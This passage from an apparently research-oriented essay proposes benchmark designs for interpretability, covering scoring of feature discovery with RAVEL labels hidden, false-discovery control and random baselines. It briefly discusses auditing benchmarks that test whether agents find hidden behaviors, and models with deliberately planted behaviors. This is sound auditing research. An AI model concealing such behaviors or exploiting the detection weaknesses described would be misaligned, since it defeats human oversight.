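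The test data must be separate from the data that suggested the variable. If a researcher screens 16,384 latents at the usual 5% significance level, about 819 will pass even if none is related to the behavior.

Supervised methods can also suggest candidate variables when they partly fail. For example, the DAS feature that worked only on certain inputs led Li and colleagues to a variable missing from their causal model.

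### How to score discovery

AuditBench is now a shared test suite for discovery, but it scores only whether an agent can name a hidden behavior, not whether it can find where in the model the behavior arises. None of the localization suites tests discovery and localization together, though their data could be used to do so.

The simplest design would hide RAVEL's labels. A method would receive the prompts without the attributes' names and submit a fixed number of features, say 100. For each of the 23 attributes, the server would pick the best feature on development data and test it on new entities. If V is the set of attributes and F(v) the feature picked for attribute v, the score would be

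$$\mathrm{recall}=\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v\in V}\mathbf{1}\big[\mathrm{Disentangle}(v,F(v))\ge t_v\big]$$

The threshold t could be set halfway between the score of a swap with no effect and the score of multi-task DAS on the same attribute. This would avoid penalizing a method for attributes that the model may not separate. A hundred random subspaces should go through the same selection, because choosing the best of many features raises the score even when the features are useless. Huang and Hahn's five tests on GPT-2 already work similarly, except that Huang and Hahn also used those tests to choose NDM's settings.

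This design measures how many known variables a method finds, but it can't count false discoveries, because a feature that matches none of the 23 attributes might represent something real that nobody listed. Models with planted variables would solve this, since the experimenter knows what was added. However, Sheshadri and colleagues warn that such narrow training may leave traces that are easier to find than behaviors that arise more diffusely. Artificial activations can't replace these models, for the same reason that Chanin couldn't use them to check RAVEL.

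A benchmark should also score the step from a feature to a hypothesis separately, so that it doesn't count a mistake like the agent's in the hardcoding audit against the dictionary.
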